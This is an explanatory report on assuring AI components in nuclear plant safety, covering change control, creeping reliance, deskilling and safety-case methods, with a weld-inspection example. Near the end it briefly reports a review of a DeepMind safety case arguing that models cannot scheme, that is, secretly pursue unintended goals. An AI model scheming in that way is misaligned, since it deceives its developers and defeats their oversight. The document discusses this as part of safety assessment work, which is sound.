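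Evidence for giving a robot wider authority has to come from conditions like those it would then work under. Participants thought that robots' operating records might support claims of modest reliability, because robots can build up many hours of use. But 10,000 hours with an empty gripper are little evidence of how a robot will carry a heavy tool, and experience at half speed does not show that the arm can stop in time at full speed. When the component's uncertainty is undetermined, the operator also needs protection that works however often the component is wrong.

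One way to control wider authority is to have it expire after a year unless someone renews it based on current evidence. The component should return to the previous stage sooner if the protection fails a test or an assumption behind the decision no longer holds.

### Setting the criteria beforehand

A team eager to promote a component may keep testing it until it passes. Suppose the component misses 10% of defects, and the team will promote it after any month in which it finds all ten planted defects. It has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing in a given month and a 92% chance of passing at least once in six months.

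The operator should fix the number of cases and the pass mark before the trial starts, and count all the results. Returning to an earlier stage should be easier than advancing to the next one. A single serious event can justify reducing the component's influence, and a shift supervisor should be able to do this without waiting for a committee.

### Why evidence expires

Testers should compare the old and retrained versions case by case, because retraining can introduce new mistakes even when the overall score improves. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 test images wrong and the retrained one gets 40 wrong. The retrained version may have corrected 35 of the old mistakes and made 25 new ones. If all 25 involve small cracks in one type of steel, a plant with a lot of that steel could be worse off.

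Performance can also change even if nobody modifies the model. Besides the ageing equipment mentioned earlier, the 2023 participants were concerned about hardware changes that affect timing or numerical precision. ONR considers monitoring even more important for AI than for other components because AI depends heavily on data.

Monitoring a component's outputs may not reveal a decline in its performance. Suppose a component examines 400 welds a week and flags about 20. Chance alone could move the weekly count by 13 in either direction. If 2% of the welds are defective and the component's detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, it will flag only two or three fewer welds a week, which is too small a change to notice amid that variation.

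A better test uses physical specimens with known defects. If staff passed 30 of them through the live equipment each month, they would see the number detected fall from about 27 to about 18. Stored images would not reveal a dirty lens, because they bypass the camera. They are useful for detecting software changes, because a frozen component should normally give the same outputs for them every time.

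When an AI component moves to a new site, its old training data becomes suspect, and ONR expects the operator to reassess and revalidate the component for its new use. General lessons from the first site can speed this up, but they apply less well if people at the new site will depend more on the AI's decisions.

### Controlling changes

An operator can manage changes as follows:

1. Freeze the model and everything else that affects its outputs.
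2. Give each combination of model, settings, software and equipment a version number, and store that number with every output.
3. Before a change, have someone who understands the component and someone who understands the plant identify what it could affect, including the protection around the component.
4. Decide what to retest and set the pass mark before seeing any results.
5. Introduce the new version at the earliest stage whose evidence the change has made doubtful.
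6. Keep the previous version ready, and check that it still works with the current equipment.

ONR does not expect complete revalidation after every change. It recommends a proportionate impact assessment that asks whether the change affects inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or later safety functions. The retests might look like this for the weld model:

| Change | Possible effect | What to retest |
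|---|---|---|
| Lower the score needed to report a defect | The model flags the same welds as before and possibly more | False alarms and reviewers' workload, using stored scores |
| Fit a new camera of the same type | Images may differ slightly | Physical specimens with known defects |
| Update the software that prepares images | Any output could change | Stored images, comparing every output, and then physical specimens |
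| Retrain the model | Any output could change, in ways that are hard to predict | Fresh cases, followed by a new silent trial |
| Move to another plant | Inputs, equipment and staff may all differ | The whole arrangement |

If an update passes whenever its defect detection rate is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's, ten updates could lower the rate from 95% to 85% without failing a test. The operator should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally approved, as well as with the previous version.

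This procedure can be harder to follow when a supplier runs the model on its own computers, because the supplier could change the model without the operator knowing. ONR wants supply arrangements to include secure, traceable updates, and notes that the operator remains legally accountable. A contract should therefore prohibit unannounced changes and give the operator access to the evidence for each new version.

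Continuous learning does not fit the procedure, because the component could change between one output and the next. The 2023 participants thought continuous learning might challenge current guidance on two conditions of a UK nuclear site licence, which cover plant modifications and operating instructions. They thought components that learn continuously were unlikely to be justifiable for safe operation, but might be useful as aids with no safety role.

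### Agreeing changes in advance: the US approach for medical devices

US regulation lets a manufacturer get some future changes to a medical device approved when it first applies to sell the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes to a device on the market generally require further submissions to the FDA. In 2019 the agency proposed approving AI changes in advance through "predetermined change control plans", which a 2022 law authorised.

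The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (finalised in August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

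For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a model on images from a new scanner if the new version detects at least 95% of urgent cases at hospitals that supplied no training data. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the version that the current guidance replaced, lists pass marks set in advance as part of a plan. It also advises that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. That version covered both automatic changes by software and changes made by people.

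Separate FDA guidance would extend the plans to all medical devices, but it was still a draft in May 2026. King & Spalding report that the draft limits a plan to "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

Few manufacturers use the plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public information on 28% of these plans lacked at least one of four elements: the list of changes, the method, the impact assessment or the arrangements for notifying users. The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, but did not identify its cause.

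A nuclear operator could use the same idea to avoid a full review of every minor change. But a pass mark for retraining is only useful if testers can measure the performance that matters. When the component's uncertainty is undetermined, an advance plan can cover changes with limited effects, such as a lower reporting threshold. For retraining, the plan could require the operator to run a new silent trial before using the new version.

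### When an adviser becomes the decider

A component's influence can grow even if nobody changes its official role. Participants in the 2023 trial discussed this as "creeping use" of AI. A reviewer under pressure may skip a check because the component has usually been right, and skip it again the next day. A manager who sees reviews taking less time may cut the number of reviewers. After a year, the component may in effect be making the decisions, although its official role is still advisory.

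The operator can detect this from its records. The figures below are invented and describe a component whose version and mix of inputs stayed the same all year.

| Record | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that reviewers overruled | 8% | 1% |
| Typical review time | 6 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Reviews in which someone opened the original images | 95% | 30% |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 92% | 61% |

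The component was frozen and its inputs were similar, so the lower override rate probably came from a change in the reviewers rather than an improvement in the component. The planted-error results confirm that the reviewers were catching less. Fifty seconds may also be too short to load and examine the images.

Postponed inspections can also show that staff rely on the component more than they should. Suppose staff must inspect every weld, whatever the component advises. If they postpone 2% of inspections when it reports a defect and 30% when it reports none, they are already using its output to decide which welds go without a timely inspection. A total count of postponed inspections would not show this, so the records have to link each inspection to the output that staff saw. The operator can also switch the component off for a day. If work stops, people depend on it more than is recorded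 in the procedures.

Someone outside the team should review these records, perhaps every three months, against limits set in advance. If reliance has grown, the operator can restore the original checks or assess the component for its new role. Rewriting the procedure to match what people already do would skip that assessment.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may get worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to point out possible growths. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

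Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience alone does not explain the result.

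The study was observational, so it cannot prove that AI caused the fall. Patients or working conditions may have differed between the two periods. A heavier workload is another possible explanation, because the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, fade or respond to training.

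Nuclear inspection is a different task, but a similar effect would weaken the fallback operators rely on. The doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the same happened to inspectors who find 90% of defects, they would find 71%. At the site with 20 defective welds, they would miss about six instead of two when the AI was unavailable.

ONR reports that regulators and industry consider skill retention particularly important when people make the final decision about an AI's output or must step in if the AI is unavailable. It wants the case for using AI to cover long-term effects on skills, awareness and safety culture. Adelard adds that even AI with minimal direct safety risk can lead people to lose skills. Neither source gives measurements from nuclear sites, so their warnings are expert judgements.

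Regular work without AI can help maintain skills, but real cases may not provide enough practice. An inspector who examines 500 welds a year, 5% of them without AI, will examine 25 unaided. If 2% of welds are defective, those 25 will include, on average, one defect every two years. The operator should therefore add specimens with known defects and record how many each inspector finds. The operator has to take the first measurement before introducing the AI, or nobody will be able to tell whether skills have declined.

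### Withdrawing a component

To withdraw a component, the operator needs another way to do the work. Suppose inspectors used to handle 40 welds a week, and the site now produces 100 because AI has made inspection faster. If the AI stops, the backlog will grow by 60 welds a week. The operator can keep enough trained staff in reserve or slow production, but should decide which before the component goes into use. Otherwise, pressure to clear the backlog may lead managers to switch a doubtful component back on.

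Switching the system off also leaves its past decisions in place. If staff discover in June that a version in use since January misses a certain type of crack, the welds it cleared may need another inspection. Staff can identify those welds from the stored version numbers, inputs and outputs. Without these records, the operator may have to reinspect every weld from that period.

Returning to an older version is quicker than returning to manual work, but the older version may not suit a new camera or material. Staff should test it on current inputs first and use the manual process until it passes.

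## Setting out the arrangements in a safety case

An operator who has restricted an AI component's role, tested its reviewers and planned for its withdrawal still has to show that these measures together make the system acceptably safe. Safety case authors in the UK nuclear industry often do this with claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false, such as "every weld receives its scheduled inspection". Evidence is factual material that supports a claim, such as inspection records. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to support the claim. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, explains the same terms.

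### Adelard's mock case

ONR and the Environment Agency reproduce the outline of the mock case that Adelard drafted for the 2023 trial. In simplified wording, it runs as follows:

- The system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
  - Satisfying the requirements implies that the system is safe, secure and environmentally sound.
    - The safety, security and environmental requirements are each sufficiently defined.
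  - The system meets the requirements.
    - It meets them initially.
    - It will meet them in the future.

No single test can confirm that a system is acceptably safe, so Adelard replaced that claim with the checkable claim that the system meets its requirements. This replacement is justified only if meeting the requirements makes the system safe, so the case needs a further claim, called a side claim, to support it. For example, if the requirements for a weld model cover its detection rate but not how soon it must report, the model could meet them all and still report a crack after the pipe has gone into service.

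The templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues have the same top-level structure. They support the side claim by showing that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. A requirement to "find defects reliably" is not well-defined, because nobody could tell from a test whether it had been met. A set of requirements that doesn't cover missing images is incomplete. A limit on false alarms is not a valid requirement for preventing missed defects, because a model could meet it by flagging nothing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to guarantee that a system using machine learning meets a requirement. They recommend defining an acceptable level as clearly as possible, or fully justifying any shortfall.

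A safety case needs one kind of evidence that the system meets its requirements now and another that it will continue to meet them. Tests of the installed version can support the claim about the present. The claim about the future depends on monitoring, maintenance and control of changes, because test results may no longer hold after a camera ages or a supplier retrains the model.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues allow five kinds of step in an argument, drawn from a study of real safety cases. The writer of a safety case can divide a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent claim, make a vague term precise, calculate or prove a result, or support the claim directly with evidence. Each step should have a side claim to justify it. Diagrams often omit side claims to save space, but a real case needs them, because a weak step is easy to overlook when nobody has written down why it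 is valid.

The evidence in a safety case also needs support. A report might appear to show a 95% detection rate but describe an older version of the model. The templates therefore separate what a report appears to show from whether it is trustworthy. Authors can support its trustworthiness with version records and proof that the testers were competent. Those records could also be wrong, so authors have to decide where to stop checking.

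### A fragment for weld inspection

The following fragment of a safety case is invented, except for the inspectors' 90% detection rate. A site makes 1,000 welds a year, and about 20 are defective. Its engineers have shown that the plant stays safe if inspection misses no more than four defects a year on average.

The site uses AI only to add inspections. An inspector examines the radiograph of each weld and records a finding before the system reveals whether the AI component flagged that weld. A second inspector examines each flagged weld and can report new defects but cannot cancel any that the first inspector reported.

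The fragment has four claims:

- **Top claim:** inspection misses no more than four defective welds a year on average, whatever the AI component outputs.
- **Schedule claim:** the component cannot remove, postpone or shorten an inspection.
- **Inspector claim:** inspectors perform as well with the component as without it, to within ten percentage points.
- **Change claim:** the operator controls changes so that the schedule and inspector claims stay true.

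Inspectors miss 10% of defects without AI, so under the inspector claim they miss at most 20% with it. Under the schedule claim, all 20 defective welds receive an inspection, so inspectors miss at most four. Extra inspections can only reduce this number. The change claim extends the result into the future. The argument doesn't use the component's failure probability, which can therefore remain undetermined.

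The limit of four missed defects comes from outside the argument. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) separates the value judgement about how safe is safe enough from the factual claim that a system meets that threshold. An assessor can dispute either, but more test results will not settle whether four missed defects are acceptable.

#### Evidence for the schedule claim

The inspection schedule is in a conventional database. The AI component's account has permission to add requests but not to edit or delete them. Testers send the database every type of message the component could produce, including blank, corrupted and repeated ones, and confirm that the scheduled inspections have not changed. Each month, staff compare the list of completed welds with the inspection records to check that every weld had a full inspection on time.

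This evidence concerns ordinary software, which engineers know how to assess. NCC Group explains that UK nuclear practice justifies computer-based systems in two ways. "Production excellence" means demonstrating good practice at every stage from specification to commissioning. "Independent confidence building measures" are a separate, thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose. Both are difficult for an AI component. Good practice in AI development is still changing, and independent assessors can often do little more than test a trained model as a black box, but neither problem applies to a database permission.

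#### Evidence for the inspector claim

For the catch-rate test described earlier, testers plant 100 radiographs with known defects among the year's work. They count only the first inspector's finding, so a defect that inspector overlooks counts as a miss even if the AI catches it afterwards.

A site can show with 95% confidence that its inspectors miss no more than 20% of defects if it plants 14 defects and the inspectors find them all. But inspectors who miss 10% of defects would have only a 23% chance of passing. If the site plants 100 defects, it can allow up to 13 misses and make the same claim, and the same inspectors would have an 88% chance of passing.

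The claim includes a margin because no test can show that inspectors perform exactly as well with AI as without it. The site also needs a baseline test from before it introduced the component, as it does for loss of skill.

#### Evidence for the change claim

The operator keeps version records, a list of the tests to repeat after each type of change, and the continuing results from planted radiographs. Staff repeat the database test whenever someone changes the database or its connection to the component.

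Retraining the model does not affect the schedule claim, because the new version can still only add requests. The operator therefore doesn't need a new collection of defective welds to prove that retraining is safe, only to find out whether the new version is useful. The operator still has to keep checking the inspector claim, because a version that performs noticeably better or worse could change how carefully people work.

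### Defeaters and their answers

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. The author of the weld fragment might record the following ones:

| Defeater | What it threatens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When inspectors fall behind, they postpone the welds they expect the AI to pass | Schedule claim | The system hides the AI's output until the inspector has recorded a finding, and staff check each month for late inspections |
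| Inspectors look less carefully because they expect the AI to catch what they miss | Inspector claim | The planted test measures this. If inspectors miss more than 13 defects in 100, the site switches the component off and investigates |
| The AI flags hundreds of welds, and the extra work makes inspectors rush | Inspector claim | The system allows at most 50 extra inspections a year, and the site sets aside staff time for them |
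| Planted defects are easier to see than real ones | Evidence for the inspector claim | Testers include defects that earlier inspectors missed and that came to light when someone cut the weld open |
| Planting makes defects more common, so inspectors look harder than they otherwise would | Evidence for the inspector claim | The site keeps planting defects at the same rate permanently |
| A bad batch of welding wire causes 40 defective welds instead of 20 | Top claim | The site stops and investigates if inspectors find many more defects than the usual 18 |

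Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If inspectors have become careless, the claim about the inspectors may be false, so their carelessness is a rebutting defeater. If the planted defects are too easy to find, the inspectors may still be doing well, but the test cannot show it. This is an undercutting defeater, and resolving it requires better evidence rather than better inspectors.

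Answering a defeater often means adding claims and evidence to the case. For example, if the author relies on a limit of 50 extra inspections to protect the inspectors, the author also has to add a claim that the limit works and test what happens when the AI flags all 1,000 welds.

Some defeaters can be only partly answered. For example, testers can plant defects that earlier inspectors missed, but not kinds of defect that nobody has ever found. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), in safety-critical industries whoever is responsible for a remaining risk decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Here, the operator could pay to cut open more welds, or record the doubt and explain why it is acceptable.

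### What happens if the AI may exempt welds

If managers now let the component exempt 400 welds from inspection, the schedule claim becomes false. The top claim then loses its support, because the calculation assumed that all 20 defective welds would be inspected. The inspector claim may still be true, but it covers only the welds that inspectors see, so better results from the planted radiographs would not restore support for the top claim.

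To rebuild the argument, the operator would need a new claim that limits the share of defective welds the component exempts. On the evidence in the fragment, that limit would have to be zero, because the inspectors may miss up to 20% of defective welds, which accounts for all four permitted misses. If stronger evidence showed that the inspectors miss only 10%, the component could exempt up to 11% of the defective welds, by the same arithmetic as earlier. But a claim that the component stays within that limit is a claim about its failure probability, which nobody can support while its uncertainty is undetermined.

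### How the main methods handle remaining doubt

Several published methods for writing AI safety cases differ in how they handle a doubt that no available evidence can remove. One such doubt might be whether a model that inspects welds detects a certain rare type of crack.

**AMLAS.** The University of York's Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) covers models trained for a specific purpose. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that AMLAS concentrates on justifying the model's training and test data, safety requirements and performance measures. Anyone who followed it would have to justify the lack of rare cracks in the test data. This would expose the gap in the data, but further argument about the model could not close it.

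**The BIG Argument.** Habli and colleagues, also at York, place AMLAS inside a larger "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" argument. A separate part covers the system around the model, including backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight. The safety case's author could therefore accept that the model may miss the rare crack and show that one-way use makes this harmless. Another part covers ethical trade-offs, such as whether finding more defects justifies a higher radiation dose for inspectors. A further part covers general-purpose models, such as language models, which are not designed for one particular system.

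A safety case suits a component whose uncertainty cannot be determined, because the argument can extend beyond the model to the surrounding system. More of the safety then depends on that system, so a vague claim about human oversight would be a serious weakness.

**Assurance 2.0.** Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and the computer scientist John Rushby developed this method partly because, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) puts it, existing safety cases were "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They want most of the argument to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the top claim must be true too. The weld fragment works this way. Most of the remaining doubt is then about the evidence, where an assessor can look for it.

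*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives in the method. Authors build a positive argument, search for defeaters, and then consider the defeaters they could not resolve. Someone must accept these unresolved defeaters before the case is complete. Authors may also be able to avoid relying on a doubtful point. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) mentions reconsidering the top-level claim and combining alternative arguments so that the conclusion needs fewer assumptions. The author could exclude the rare crack from the top-level claim and give the plant separate protection against it, or add an ultrasonic test that does not depend on radiographs.

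It is less clear how much doubt an author may accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about AI misuse for cyberattacks. One claim was that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day, but the evidence for it had an unresolved defeater. For the exercise, the researchers assumed that the remaining doubt was minor and, following the method, ignored it when weighing the evidence. They also found that practitioners have to propose their own confidence thresholds.

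Calling a doubt minor implies some idea of its size, which is a problem when the uncertainty cannot be determined. An author can judge the doubt by its consequences instead. In the weld fragment, the doubt about the rare crack is minor because the normal inspection stays in place even if the AI misses that crack every time.

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles. It works alongside ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so some uncertainty can remain as long as the risk it leaves is reasonable.

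*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) summarises work by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd on how an unpredictable, complex and partly unknown environment leads to "assurance uncertainty", which is uncertainty about how confident anyone can be that a claim is or will be satisfied. The paper restates this as a residual risk that must be acceptable by society's moral standards, and argues that measures to reduce it must address the causes of the uncertainty. For the rare crack, the cause is a lack of examples, so collecting specimens might help, but a faster computer would not.

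Expressing doubt as a risk makes it easier to compare with other risks. Without a probability, however, the comparison works only if something limits the harm, as one-way use does. In the UK, the remaining risk must also be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### Should confidence in an argument have a number?

A number would help an operator decide which claim needs more evidence and help an assessor compare cases. The weld fragment already contains one defensible number, the 95% confidence from the planted test, which is based on a sample of 100 radiographs. No similar sample supports the judgement that planted defects resemble real ones.

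Suppose an assessor nevertheless assigns 95% confidence to each of ten judgements, all of which must be true for the top claim to hold. If the judgements are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 60%. If at most one can be false, the chance is 50%. If they can only be false together, through a single cause such as a dishonest contractor, it is 95%. The result depends mostly on how the doubts are related, and the assessor has no data about that.

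One alternative is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes a measure called Baconian probability, written as the number of resolved defeaters followed by the total. If five of the weld fragment's six defeaters are resolved, its score is 5|6. This measure does not define how much confidence increases when an author resolves a defeater, and it gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one. The fragment's author could add ten trivial defeaters and resolve them all, which would raise the score to 15|16 without making the site any safer.

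Assurance 2.0 allows authors to use subjective probabilities to assess how strongly evidence supports a claim. But *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's position that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues likewise say that methods of calculating confidence are a research topic, and expect many authors to answer the defeaters and then judge the result "adequate".

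Words can also be ambiguous, since two people can both call a case adequate when one means 70% and the other 99%. Showing what happens if a doubt turns out to be justified is more informative. For example, if real defects are harder to see than planted ones and inspectors miss 30% of them, they will miss six a year, when only four are permitted. The operator can then decide whether to pay for more evidence, even though nobody can say how likely the doubt is to be justified.

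*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask the developer for its confidence in the top-level claim or, at least, which parts of the case it considers weakest. When a component's uncertainty cannot be determined, the list of weak parts will usually be more useful than a confidence estimate, because it gives the reviewer something to investigate. Numbers are still appropriate where a representative sample supports them.

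### Do safety cases confirm what their authors want to believe?

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues cite the inquiry as a warning that safety cases can turn into bureaucracy that does little to improve safety.

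Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in 2011 that people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence against it. In her view, engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do when they analyse hazards.

This bias can easily affect the safety case for an AI component, because a team can choose from many test sets, performance measures and model versions, and may sincerely believe that the most favourable result is the most relevant. When the true failure probability is unknown, the team has no obvious way to see that it is wrong.

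Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can build the search for problems into the method. Assurance 2.0 requires authors to look for defeaters and record them, and encourages counter-cases, which are arguments that a claim is false. Someone writing a counter-case for the weld fragment might notice that the 12 misses in 100 planted defects could be 3 in 50 by day and 9 in 50 at night. The team as a whole would pass, but the night shift would have missed 18%, and 50 defects are too few to show that its real miss rate is below 20%.

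However, authors can choose defeaters that they know how to answer, and listing serious ones does not resolve them. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case found the second problem. The case argued that the company's models lacked the ability to "scheme", or secretly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. The company identified important defeaters but stated that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They concluded that nobody can accept the remaining risks of a case whose defeaters are unmitigated.

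Independent challenge is therefore also necessary. The same review suggests that reviewers work out the remaining risk for themselves before they read the developer's assessment, so that it does not influence them. ONR states that an independent regulatory team will make any future decisions about AI systems in the nuclear industry. This separation is useful because people who have spent months helping a company develop an idea may want it to succeed.

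Even independent reviewers may miss the same problems as the author if they see only the documents that the author selected. They should be able to examine the raw results and plant some defects of their own. Specialists who review many cases may also favour the methods they helped to create. Adelard, for example, helped to develop Assurance 2.0 and makes software for writing such cases.

It is still unclear how much safety cases achieve. Habli and colleagues date their first use to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and describe how other industries adopted them after major accidents. But they acknowledge critics' point that robust evidence that safety cases are effective is lacking, and that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible. Defeaters and independent reviews are reasonable answers to Leveson's criticism, though they too are supported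 more by argument than by measured results. Setting pass marks in advance, as in the staged introduction, also leaves less room for favourable interpretation.

### Common faults for an assessor to look for

The following faults can make a safety case for an AI component look stronger than it is.

| Fault | How it shows | What the assessor should request |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence score used as a probability | A score of 0.98 becomes "a 2% chance of error" in a risk calculation | Results from labelled cases at the same site, with the same version, grouped by score |
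| "A human checks it" without a measured catch rate | The case lists reviewers' qualifications and signatures, but not how many planted errors they caught | Results of a planted-error test at the normal workload, for each kind of error |
| A monitor trained on the same data as the component | Both have the same data set in their records, and the author multiplies their failure rates as if they were independent | A test of how often both fail together, or a monitor that uses a simple sensor |
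| A benefit claimed without a bound | The case gives the hours or radiation dose saved when the AI is right, but no limit on how often it is wrong | The failure rate at which the benefit disappears, and evidence that the real rate is lower |
| A test result from a different setting | The site, date or version in the test report does not match the top claim | An explanation of each difference, or a new test |
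| An advisory component that replaces a safety task | The case calls the AI "information only", but the staffing plan has fewer inspections | A list of everything people will stop doing or postpone because of the output |
| One safeguard counted as two | Two safeguards depend on the same camera, power supply or person | A list of shared parts, and an analysis of what happens when each one fails |
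| Only easy defeaters | Every defeater has a complete answer, and all of them came from the project team | Defeaters from independent reviewers, and the name of the person who accepted each remaining doubt |

The assessor should trace each fault up to the top claim before deciding how serious it is. In the weld fragment, misreading the AI's confidence score would do little harm, because no claim depends on the score. If the AI could exempt welds, the same mistake could leave a cracked weld in service.
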